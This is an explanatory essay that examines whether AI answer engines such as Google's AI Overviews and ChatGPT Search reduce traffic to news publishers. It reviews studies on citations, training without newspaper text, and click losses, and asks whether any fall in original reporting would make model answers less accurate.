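# Whether AI answer engines erode the original reporting that keeps models accurate

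## How answer engines use the news, and the loop that critics fear

An answer engine uses a language model to write answers to questions, usually after searching the web. Widely used examples include Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of some search results, and ChatGPT Search, the web-search function of OpenAI's chatbot. When someone asks about a strike, a court ruling or a school closure, the facts in the answer often come from a journalist's original reporting. The person can read those facts without visiting the publisher that paid the journalist. Critics fear that over time publishers will lose readers and therefore income, so they will employ fewer reporters, leaving later models with fewer facts to draw on.

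Critics worry about primary reporting, which establishes facts first-hand through interviews, attendance, records or investigation. News sites also publish a lot of other material, such as rewritten agency copy, comment on another outlet's scoop and lightly edited press releases. If nine of the ten sites carrying a story rewrote it from the tenth, the public can lose any of the nine and still know what happened.

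It also concerns truthfulness, which here means how closely a model's factual statements match the world. This is different from sincerity and from fidelity to a source, since an answer can repeat an article perfectly and still be false if the reporter got it wrong. Declining to answer makes a system less useful but not less truthful.

### One fact, from the council chamber to the answer

Suppose a town council votes five to four on a Tuesday night to close a branch library at the end of June. The only reporter in the room writes down who voted which way and afterwards asks the member who changed sides why. The minutes the council publishes some weeks later will include the count, but the reason is recorded only in the reporter's notebook. The local paper pays for the reporter's work whether or not anybody reads the story.

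By midnight the article is on the paper's website. Over the next few hours, several crawlers (programs that copy web pages) fetch it. One belongs to a search engine, which adds the page to its index. Another may be gathering text to train a future model. Usually nobody pays the paper at this point, although some AI companies now pay some publishers for a licence.

On Wednesday a resident hears a rumour and types a question about the library. A conventional search engine shows a headline, a line or two of text and a link, which the resident follows to find out more. The paper has traditionally earned money from such visits. Advertisers pay it a small sum each time the page displays their advertisements, and after a few free articles it may ask the resident to subscribe. The search engine earns money from advertisements next to its results.

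With an answer engine, the same question triggers a background search, and the system copies text from the article into the model's input. The resident reads that the council voted 5–4 to close the branch at the end of June after one member changed sides, with a link to the newspaper beside the sentence. If the resident follows the link, the newspaper earns what it would have earned before. Otherwise, it has paid to report the fact and receives nothing from this reader.

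A year later, the article may be in a new model's training data. The model can then mention the vote in an answer without a search or a link.

### Copies in exchange for visits

Since the 1990s search engines have copied much of the public web without paying for it, and publishers have mostly welcomed the copying because the links brought them readers. These visits are called referrals. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), a study of American browsing records, describes them as the connection between supplying information and having a chance to attract readers, customers and contributors. The exchange had no contract. A publisher could block the crawler at any time, but one that did so alone disappeared from the results while its competitors stayed.

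Visits to a newspaper's site fund its reporters indirectly. Advertising income rises with page views, and subscription income depends on visits too, since most people read a paper a few times before they pay for it. Both go into a shared budget that the editor spends on reporters. A story about a council vote may never earn back what it cost, so readers who came for the football results or a recipe partly pay for it. A paper can therefore lose its council reporter because fewer people visit the football page, even if no answer engine ever uses the council story.

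The exchange had weakened before language models arrived. In 2007 Google began to mix results from its own services, such as maps and YouTube, into the results page, and in 2012 it added panels showing facts about a person or place. Features like these made zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, more common. But they suited short facts that fit in a database, such as a height or an opening time. A language model can compose a reply to almost any question, including one whose answer appears only in a news article.

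This may not necessarily reduce visits to publishers' sites. Shi and colleagues cite older research on content aggregators, services that collect other sites' material. That research found that a summary can satisfy readers without a visit to the source, but can also lead them to a source they would never have found.

### Crawlers, robots.txt, training and retrieval

A crawler downloads the pages on a list of web addresses and adds the links it finds to the list. It returns often to sites that change often, so news sites get many crawler visits. The downloaded pages can be used to build a search index, train a model, or answer a question that someone is asking at that moment. Some companies run a separate crawler for each purpose, and some use one for several. A publisher that wants to stay in search results but keep its articles out of model training can allow one use and refuse the other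 only if it can tell them apart.

Publishers usually refuse AI crawlers through robots.txt, a plain text file that states which crawlers may copy which pages. The file cannot block a crawler, so compliance is voluntary. For years, a publisher that objected to AI training had to identify every company's crawler and write a rule for each. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, from October 2026, committed the company to honouring one shared signal against training in the following months. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* listed Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as the other participants. The signal governs how the companies use the text, not whether their crawlers may fetch it. Its scope also differs by company. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google,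 the signal will also cover "grounding", in which the company's Gemini model bases an answer on web pages that the system has looked up.

Before a model is released, it learns from enormous quantities of text in a process called training. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Those numbers come to hold many facts, but no record of which page each came from and nothing about events after the text was collected. According to the Associated Press's *ChatGPT will now work as a search engine* (2024), the first ChatGPT, released in 2022, had learned from huge amounts of online text but could not answer questions about current events.

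Retrieval fills that gap by fetching web pages when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, adds extracts from the resulting pages to the model's input, and has the model write a reply from them. ChatGPT can search automatically, depending on the question, or when the user clicks an icon. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) named two sources of material, outside search providers and publishing partners that deliver their content directly. With retrieval, an answer engine depends less on what its model memorised and more on somebody having recently published the fact, so even the largest model could not answer Wednesday's question about the library if nobody had reported on the meeting.

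### From the first launches to late 2026

Google released AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. Reid (2024), the company's head of search, announced the summaries in *Generative AI in Search*, subtitled "Let Google do the searching for you". By the end of October, they were available in more than 100 countries.

ChatGPT Search followed on 31 October 2024, at first for paying subscribers and people on a waiting list. OpenAI opened it to everyone with an account on 16 December and to people without one on 5 February 2025. The company presented the product as an opportunity for publishers and named more than a dozen news and magazine groups that had given it feedback, including Reuters, Le Monde and News Corp. The Associated Press, one of those partners, noted on launch day that the product could affect traffic from people seeking news.

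In March 2025 Google began testing AI Mode, a conversational search page where a written answer replaces the list of links. It expanded the feature globally that October. By July 2026 Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, according to its chief executive on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

Answer engines are now widely used. Pichai (2026) said in a May speech, *I/O 2026*, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, passed 1 billion users in October, by the company's own count (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users in November, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

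*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI as putting ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly one-fifth of Google's. The comparison is rough because, according to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search, not those the model answers from memory, and nobody has said where the figure for Google comes from. Shi and colleagues also note that since August 2026 the European Commission has classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

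Conventional search has not collapsed. Google's search queries were growing in the autumn of 2026 at their fastest yearly rate in five years, Pichai said in remarks reported in Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, and queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional ones. All of these figures cover every kind of question, from recipes to computer code, so they do not show how many people use answer engines to follow the news.

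### Four claims

People who describe the damage often do so in one breath. Traffic to American news sites is plummeting as technology companies move users to AI interfaces, wrote Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, and the change is driving layoffs and consolidation among publishers. That account already contains several steps, and the full loop has four:

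1. Answers reduce visits. People who use answer engines open fewer of the publishers' pages than they would have opened otherwise.
2. Fewer visits reduce revenue. Publishers earn less from advertising and subscriptions and do not make up the difference elsewhere.
3. Less revenue reduces reporting. Publishers respond by employing fewer people to establish facts first-hand.
4. Less reporting makes models less accurate. Answers contain more errors because nobody has established and published the facts they need.

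Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. On visits, Google says its AI features increase the total number of searches and send websites billions of clicks every week. Pichai gave no earlier figure for comparison, so this one doesn't show whether publishers receive more or fewer visits than before. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions were accompanied by a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, though people use the two for different tasks and some ChatGPT sessions involve no web search. They also note that an answer engine affects publishers both through the visits it sends and through the conventional searches it replaces. A site can therefore receive many visits from ChatGPT's links and still end up with fewer readers overall.

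Visits could fall without much loss of revenue if the lost visitors had only glanced at one page and never subscribed, or if payments from AI companies covered the gap. Even if revenue fell, reporting might hold up, because a publisher can stop printing or give up its office before it dismisses a reporter, and because charities and public broadcasters fund reporting for reasons other than revenue. Reporting could also shrink for reasons unrelated to answer engines. Newspapers were losing advertising to other websites long before 2024, so the number of closed newsrooms is weak evidence of AI's effect.

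The effect on models' accuracy depends on which reporting disappears. Models will probably answer questions about a minister's press conference as well as before if one of the forty reporters there stops attending. But if a council loses the only reporter who covers its meetings, models may still be able to get the vote from the minutes, with no source for the reasons behind it.

The size of each effect also matters, because the effects multiply. If a newspaper depends on visits for half its income and loses 30% of them, its income falls by 15%. If it protects its newsroom by cutting reporting only half as steeply, reporting falls by 7.5%. The effect on models could be smaller or larger than that, depending on whether the newspaper dropped stories that other outlets also covered or stories that only it covered. If the missing stories led to errors, all four claims would be true of this newspaper,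 but the damage could still be modest.

The loop also requires people to keep using answer engines after the answers get worse. Residents who caught a false answer about the library might go back to the newspaper, and its visits would recover. But such errors are hardest to notice when no reporter covered what happened.

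## What models take from reporting

Losing reporters can make models less accurate only if accurate answers depend on reporting. Answers to some questions depend on it almost entirely, though many others hardly do. The facts that reporters gather reach answers through training and retrieval, and a fall in reporting would affect the two differently.

### Training and retrieval compared

An article in a model's training data can shape its answers for as long as people use the model, even if the newspaper that published it has closed. The model has to retrieve anything published after its cutoff date, when its developers stopped adding text. Retrieval works only while the page is online, the search system can find it and the publisher lets the crawler in.

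*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much web search improves chatbots' accuracy on recent news. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers had a language model write 150 five-option multiple-choice questions from stories that six regional BBC services had just published. Each question asked for a detail, such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on. When the researchers switched search off for the questions from the US and Canada service, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

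Blind guessing would score 20%, so the models got a lot right without looking anything up. Some of that is luck, since a model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Old reporting can also help with new questions, because a new story tends to involve familiar people and places. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of American-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia, and a model that has learned from years of coverage of such talks can make a decent guess.

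These scores slightly overstate the chatbots' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70%. The BBC's stories are also easy to find on the web, and the researchers expect worse results for less prominent outlets. The test shows how much questions about that day's news depend on retrieval, and typical questions depend on it far less.

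Retrieval also fetches old material. Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, argues in a 2024 brief, *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, that AI companies should pay for news. The brief cites a figure from the start-up Miso.ai that 80% of the answers from its question-answering service drew on material more than 30 days old. If a newspaper closes and its website goes offline, answer engines can therefore lose its archive as well as its future stories.

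### What reasoning can supply

Models reason much better than they did a few years ago, and for some subjects this makes up for less reporting. A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so a model that has learned them can find an unpublished proof, and a computer can check it. A model can also test the code it writes by running it. Settled science is in textbooks and journals, and newspapers mostly repeat what those say.

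A model can't deduce how council members voted from other facts. Nine members can vote 5–4 to close a library in 126 different ways. A model that had each member's party and voting record could estimate which of these were likely, but not determine which one happened. A member's reason for changing sides is even harder to infer, because no text contains it unless the member told somebody who wrote it down.

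Reasoning can sometimes recover a fact that no journalist reported, if other records imply it. For example, a model can work out which council member switched sides between two meetings, but only if it has the minutes listing the votes. An AI system could also watch a recording of the meetings, or phone the member and ask, but then it would be doing the reporter's job, and somebody would have to pay for that too. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes language models as "information synthesizers, not original information producers", which is about right for council meetings, though too sweeping for mathematics.

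Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 chatbot errors from the BBC test by cause, using three language models as judges. In 39% of cases the system had found nothing useful, and these cases were concentrated in local matters, such as village incidents and administrative details. In another 33% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered 10–12% because they had found English-language maritime reports. Only 3% of the errors came from misreading the right page. In 8% the model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning, so more reasoning would not necessarily have helped.

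Answers on some other subjects depend very little on news. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited the links that the answer engines ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity gave in English answers to mental-health questions. Government and public bodies accounted for 22.6% of the links, academic sources for 21.6% and news organisations for 0.7%. Answers about the symptoms of depression would probably stay much the same if every newspaper closed.

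### How often answers cite the news

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counted 366,087 links in answers from 12 search models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers date from March to May 2025 and come from a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply. Yang checked each link against a list of known news outlets, and 9% led to an outlet on the list.

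In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead put the same 11,000 real Google queries to several systems, with 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The queries came from a collection published in 2019, so they leave out recent events, where news matters most. Even so, news made up a larger share of the links from both answer engines in the table than of those in Google's ordinary results.

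| Questions | System | Share of links that led to news sites | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own questions, spring 2025 | OpenAI's search models | 19% | Yang |
| Users' own questions, spring 2025 | Google's Gemini with search | 8% | Yang |
| Users' own questions, spring 2025 | Perplexity | 8% | Yang |
| Old Google queries | GPT-4o mini with search | 7.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| Old Google queries | AI Overviews | 2.4% | Huang and colleagues |
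| Old Google queries | Ordinary Google results | 1.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| Mental health, in English | ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity | 0.7% | *Sources of Truth* |

In Yang's data, news made up a larger share of the links from OpenAI's models than from Perplexity's, but Perplexity's gave more news links per answer. OpenAI's models gave fewer than two links of any kind per answer, while Perplexity's gave more than nine. That works out to about one news link for every three OpenAI answers and seven for every ten Perplexity answers. Yang also left 60% of all links unclassified, and some of those may lead to small local papers missing from the list of outlets.

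The shares also depend on which questions a system answers. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues collected Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini's answers for 11,500 queries in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview for 51.5% of the queries that best represented everyday use, but for only 8.1% of a separate sample of trending topics and 4.8% of topics that had begun trending within the past five days. So at that time AI Overviews rarely appeared for questions that required fresh reporting.

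The results for politics were different. When the researchers asked what individual American politicians were known for, Google produced an AI Overview 93.8% of the time. Those summaries cited the New York Times, Politico and the Associated Press more often than ordinary search results did, and Congress's website less often.

It is unclear whether answer engines favour large sites or small ones. Aral and colleagues ran 12,000 queries in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, covering 243 countries. They found that AI answers linked more to the thousand most visited websites, and less to little-visited sites, than ordinary search results did. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, the thousand most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini's answers. The two teams used different queries and different measures of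 popularity. Both also ranked sites of every kind together, so their results don't show how local newspapers fare.

### When a publisher blocks Google's AI crawler

A website can block "Google-Extended" in its robots.txt file to refuse Google the use of its pages for training Gemini and grounding Gemini's answers. Google says that this does not affect the site's search ranking, and that AI Overviews can still use the site.

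Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Reuters. Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews both drew on each publisher for at least 20 queries. All 21 had opted out of Google-Extended, and Google appears to have respected that choice. Gemini used other sites to answer the questions.

AI Overviews also less often cited sites that refused Google-Extended, which is harder to explain because AI Overviews still had access to them. Among sites that appeared for the same query, AI Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary search to cite those that refused, even after the study allowed for popularity and subject matter. But the study looked at sites at only one point in time, so the difference may come from something else about the sites that refused, such as a paywall. It also measured only citations,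 and a publisher's traffic could change by more or less than its citations.

In the BBC test, models could answer correctly without citing the BBC. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its stories without permission. Every question came from a BBC story, and xAI's Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5 still answered 85.0% of the questions correctly and Claude 90.4%, because they had found the same facts on other pages.

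### Hidden dependence

Some of those other pages belonged to news organisations that may have sent their own reporters, in which case the answer didn't depend on the BBC. Others may have rewritten the BBC's story. Suzgun and colleagues could not separate the two, so their results don't show how much the chatbots relied on the BBC in particular. In either case, somebody had to establish the fact first, and it may not have been the publisher of the cited page.

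Answer engines also take reporting indirectly, most clearly through Wikipedia. The English edition was the most cited source in the BBC test, even though the questions were about that day's news and most were not in English. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini with search cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries and AI Overviews did so for 28%. The text of the summaries also drew more heavily on Wikipedia than on other cited pages. Wikipedia's rules forbid editors to add facts they have discovered themselves, so they must cite published sources, which for recent events are usually news stories. Researchers who count links would classify an answer based on such an article as coming from an encyclopedia, although most of its content came from reporters.

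The same thing can happen to the library story. A resident reads it in the local paper and posts the result of the vote on a town forum. A regional news aggregator rewrites the story, and a Wikipedia editor adds a sentence to the article about the town. An answer engine then cites the forum. This does not count as a news citation, although none of these pages would have mentioned the vote without the paper's coverage. None of the citation studies traced cited pages back to their own sources, so the extent of this indirect dependence on reporting is unknown.

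Some cited pages may not have a human author. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classed about 16% of the cited pages it could collect as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. These figures are approximate because software that detects AI text makes mistakes. A page that a language model wrote about an event must have taken its facts from elsewhere, which adds another step between the reporter and the answer.

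Citation counts can also overstate reliance on reporting. An answer may link to a newspaper for an inflation figure that the national statistics office published the same morning. Without the newspaper, the system could have linked to the statistics office and given an equally accurate answer.

### Training models without newspapers

Researchers can test the training route more directly by leaving newspapers out of the training text and seeing what changes. The best-known early experiment took place in Norway, where the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose work trains AI. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

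The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 40 billion words, leaving out nearly all copyrighted books and newspapers. They then trained copies of it further on different kinds of text. Adding nine billion words of newspapers raised the average score on a set of Norwegian-language tasks by 6.37%, while adding fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

There are reasons to be careful about treating the 6.37% gain as strong evidence for newspapers. The original model did not receive the extra training that its copies did, which may account for part of the gain, though the fiction model received the same extra training and got worse. Many of the tasks tested translation, summarising, grammar and similar skills, so a higher score may reflect better Norwegian rather than more knowledge of events. When the team started from Mistral 7B, which had already learned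 from a great deal of mostly English text, adding the copyrighted books and newspapers made very little difference. Today's commercial models have learned from far more text than the Norwegian models, so the 6.37% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

A later experiment in English found almost no effect from removing news publishers and sites that refuse AI crawlers. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first learned from a large collection of web pages. For the second, they removed every site whose robots.txt file refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% more of the text. Across ten tests of general knowledge, language and common sense,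 the models averaged 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, respectively. Removing the news publishers also caused no drop on questions about political claims or facts that change over time.

Fan and colleagues think the models learned the same facts from republished articles and other sources, and they checked this for the New York Times. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page on the newspaper's site. After they removed all the sites that refused crawlers, including the newspaper's own, 0.267% still did. About three-quarters of the overlap survived, much of it in republished articles, so the training data still had a hidden dependence on the newspaper's reporting.

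Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without news sites answered 27.3%. They read this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 16 questions in 1,000 could easily be chance. The small models had learned little from the newspaper even when its articles were in the training text. A 7-billion-parameter model from another developer got 36.4%, so larger models have more of this knowledge and could lose more of it. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model.

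Medical text was harder to replace. When the team restored text from medical sites that had refused crawlers, adding it late in training, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of medical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set about public health and science. When they restored text from news sites instead, scores on questions from Reuters articles fell from 65.1 to 64.6.

Some developers already train without pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly available model, describes how its developers removed such pages even if a crawl had collected them before the site refused.

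These experiments, however, took newspapers' own websites out of a training set but left in the republished copies, Wikipedia articles and forum threads that drew on the same stories. To test whether less reporting makes models less accurate, researchers would have to delete every text that depended on a reporter's work, and nobody has a way to identify them all. The experiments suggest that a developer can manage without newspapers' permission, but they don't show how accurate its models would be if the newspapers had never done the reporting.

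### A small share of the text, and sometimes the only source

News makes up a fairly small part of models' training data, and some people conclude that models would lose little without it. Radsch put news and media at 13% of one widely used web dataset. The publishers that Fan and colleagues removed supplied about 4% of their dataset, which was already missing many large newspapers. The figures differ because the datasets do.

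Reporting's share of the training text measures its volume, but a model's accuracy depends on whether the same facts are available elsewhere. A 500-word article about a council's vote to close a library branch would make up about half a millionth of one per cent of a 100-billion-word training set, yet it may be the only text that explains the council's decision. Reports of a World Cup final take up far more space, but a developer could delete 99% of them and the score would still be in the training set.

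This supports the publishers' case but also weakens it, because most news text repeats facts that many outlets carry. General-knowledge tests would not detect the loss of a town's only reporter, because most of their questions are about things that many sources describe. A better test would use questions about facts that only one newspaper had established, and compare models trained with and without its stories and everything derived from them.

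Training is also a poor way to pass on such facts, because models learn a fact more reliably when it appears many times and may never pick up one that appeared once in a small-town paper. An answer engine probably depends on retrieval to find the reason for the library vote. If the paper lost its council reporter, a model's general knowledge would hardly change, and the loss would appear first in answers about the council's next meeting.

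## What AI answers do to visits

Publishers complained about Google's use of their stories long before language models could write answers. That dispute was about news aggregators such as Google News, which show headlines and perhaps a sentence from many outlets, with links to the full stories. A page of headlines, like an AI answer, could replace a visit to a publisher's site or lead to an extra one.

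When stories disappeared from Google News, economists could compare how many readers it brought to publishers with how many it took from them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) review the results in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. Google closed the service in Spain in December 2014, and one study estimated that overall news consumption fell by roughly 20%. Publishers' sites also lost visits when Associated Press stories were temporarily missing from Google News. The effects were weaker in Germany, where an opt-in policy began in October 2014 and the losses fell mostly on outlets that did not opt in. On balance, aggregators seem to have brought publishers more readers than they took.

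A resident can learn from a headline about the library vote that there is a story to read, but a full AI answer may leave no need to read it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, describe this as a shift "from routing demand to fulfilling it". The links in answers could also lead people to a publisher, and we can't tell from the aggregator studies which effect is larger.

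### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

The strongest evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The 1,065 participants each installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google, 374 to a version without AI Overviews and 295 to AI Mode. When it removed an overview, it moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

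Random assignment matters because Google chooses which searches get an overview. It may choose questions that people can answer quickly, which might get fewer clicks even without an overview. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group that never saw them, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without one.

Their main outcome was organic clicks, which are unpaid clicks from anywhere on the results page to outside websites, including clicks on the overview's own links. The marketing news site PPC Land reported from the paper's June revision that, on searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.37 organic clicks per search when they could see it and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Overviews therefore cut clicks by 39.8%. The April draft had 0.38 and 0.61, a cut of 38%.

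| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search that triggered an overview | 0.37 | 0.62 | June |
| Share of those searches with no outside click | 73% | 54% | June |
| Sponsored clicks per search that triggered an overview | 0.02 | 0.02 | April |
| Organic clicks per search that triggered no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | April |
| Searches per person over two weeks | 98 | 93 | April |
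| Organic clicks per person over two weeks | 51 | 60 | April |

The extension didn't alter searches that triggered no overview, and on those searches the two groups clicked about equally often, so they probably didn't differ in some other way. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, so publishers lost visits while Google's advertisers apparently did not. But people clicked so few advertisements that the experiment could have missed a modest change.

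The 39.8% figure applies only to searches with an overview, which were 41% of the total. Across all their searches, people who saw overviews made about 51 organic clicks in two weeks, compared with about 60 for people who didn't. That is roughly 15% fewer, or 13% if the small difference on unaffected searches was due to chance. The overall loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches, even if the effect on each search stays the same.

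### Which clicks disappear

Google put the overview at the top of the page in more than 87% of cases, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. Hiding an overview in the top position raised organic clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no measurable difference. Position may explain only part of this difference, because Google chooses where each overview goes and may put it lower for questions a summary can't fully answer.

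Sites that ranked first lost the most clicks, and the losses were smaller for each result further down. People clicked the first organic result in about 12% of searches with an overview at the top, compared with 23% when the extension hid the overview. A newspaper at the top of the results therefore has more to lose than one on the second page.

The loss of clicks also seems to depend on the kind of search. Clicks clearly fell for informational searches, in which people want to find something out, and these made up 71% of the total. The experiment found no statistically detectable effect on searches meant to reach a particular website or buy something, but it included fewer of them.

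Overviews did not make people noticeably happier with Google. Both groups rated it about four out of five for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving the experience. That seems fair, but someone who saved ten seconds on a few dozen searches might not remember it in a survey two weeks later.

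A search without a click can also be a success. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) discusses such searches at Microsoft, where researchers test changes to a search engine. It uses the term "good abandonment" for cases in which people leave because the results page has already answered their question. A click, meanwhile, may lead to a useless page. So the rise in zero-click searches doesn't mean that people failed to find what they wanted, although the publisher loses the visit whether they did or not.

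The participants were paid volunteers who searched often and used Chrome on a desktop computer. The results may differ on phones, where the screen is smaller and an overview may show no sources until the user taps it. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people who keep getting answers from Google gradually stop thinking of visiting a newspaper's site.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. People clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

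Google dismissed an earlier report of these findings, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The data are limited because the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the people in the study had made their searches, and so could not be sure who had seen an overview. They also did not assign overviews at random. However, Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that such comparisons may be roughly accurate. In the April draft, people using ordinary Google clicked 40% less on searches with an overview than on searches without one, and the experiment estimated the effect at 38%.

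Shi and colleagues cite a second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, whose title gives the same conclusion: *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience*.

### The group that got AI Mode

The extension redirected every Google search by the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode. Many objected. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed another that forces Google to show a plain list of links. Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory because the people who stayed were probably those who minded AI Mode least.

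Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. The gap per question may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation, including any clicks after follow-up questions, as one search. People who stayed also rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower on the five-point scale.

Participants had to use AI Mode for everything, even to reach a website they already had in mind, and Google has developed it since, so the experiment doesn't show that people will reject it. Google merged AI Overviews and AI Mode in July 2026, after the experiment, and nobody has yet measured the combined product in the same way. If it works more like AI Mode than like the old results page, 39.8% may understate the current effect.

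### Wikipedia before and after the launch

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied how the launch of Google's AI Overviews affected Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of how many people reach each article from a search engine. Google began showing overviews to American users by default in May 2024, but not to users in Germany or France until 2025. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

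Search visits to the English articles fell from an average of 4,222 a month before the launch to 3,559 afterwards, or 15.7%. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, and AI Overviews can't explain that. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits, which is 5.45% lower than the 89.2% that the German ones kept. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute that 5.45% loss to AI Overviews. Comparing English with French instead gives a loss of 4.82%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that English and German visits would have changed by the same proportion if Google had never launched the feature.

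These losses are much smaller than the 39.8% in the experiment, mainly because the Wikipedia figures include many visits from people who never saw an overview. The experiment counted clicks on searches where an overview would have appeared. The Wikipedia figures cover visits from every search engine and country, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

A rough calculation shows how far this dilutes the effect. Suppose 40% of the search visits would have come from the United States, Google supplied 90% of those, 41% of the searches behind them triggered an overview, and overviews removed 39.8% of the clicks from those searches. Wikipedia would then lose 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.41 × 0.398 of its search visits, or 5.9%. The two results are compatible, though the close match is partly luck. Google probably showed overviews on fewer American searches in 2024 than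 in 2026, but from August 2024 it also showed them in Britain and India.

The difference may have other causes. Wikipedia is one of the sources that AI summaries cite most often, so links in the overviews may have made up for some of the lost visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that the volunteers in the experiment were more active and knowledgeable than most Google users.

The Wikipedia estimate is less certain than the experiment's. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, which Zhang and colleagues cited in May 2026. The current version still includes a comparison with Japanese articles that gives 16.53%, but it covers a shorter period and a less similar readership. Five months of data before the launch is also a short period for establishing how English and German visits normally move. The result still holds if the two drifted apart afterwards by up to 40%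 of the largest change seen before the launch, a fairly small margin.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that, because Wikipedia is so large, even a 5% loss comes to about 100 million visits a month. Their estimate excludes the further pages people would have opened by following links within the site.

### What ChatGPT sends and what it replaces

Shi and colleagues studied desktop browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap was still about 29 percentage points when they compared the two services within the same household, so it doesn't arise simply because different people use them. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from one of its links in ten months, compared with about a tenth of those that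 used Google. ChatGPT's monthly rate rose during the study, from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%.

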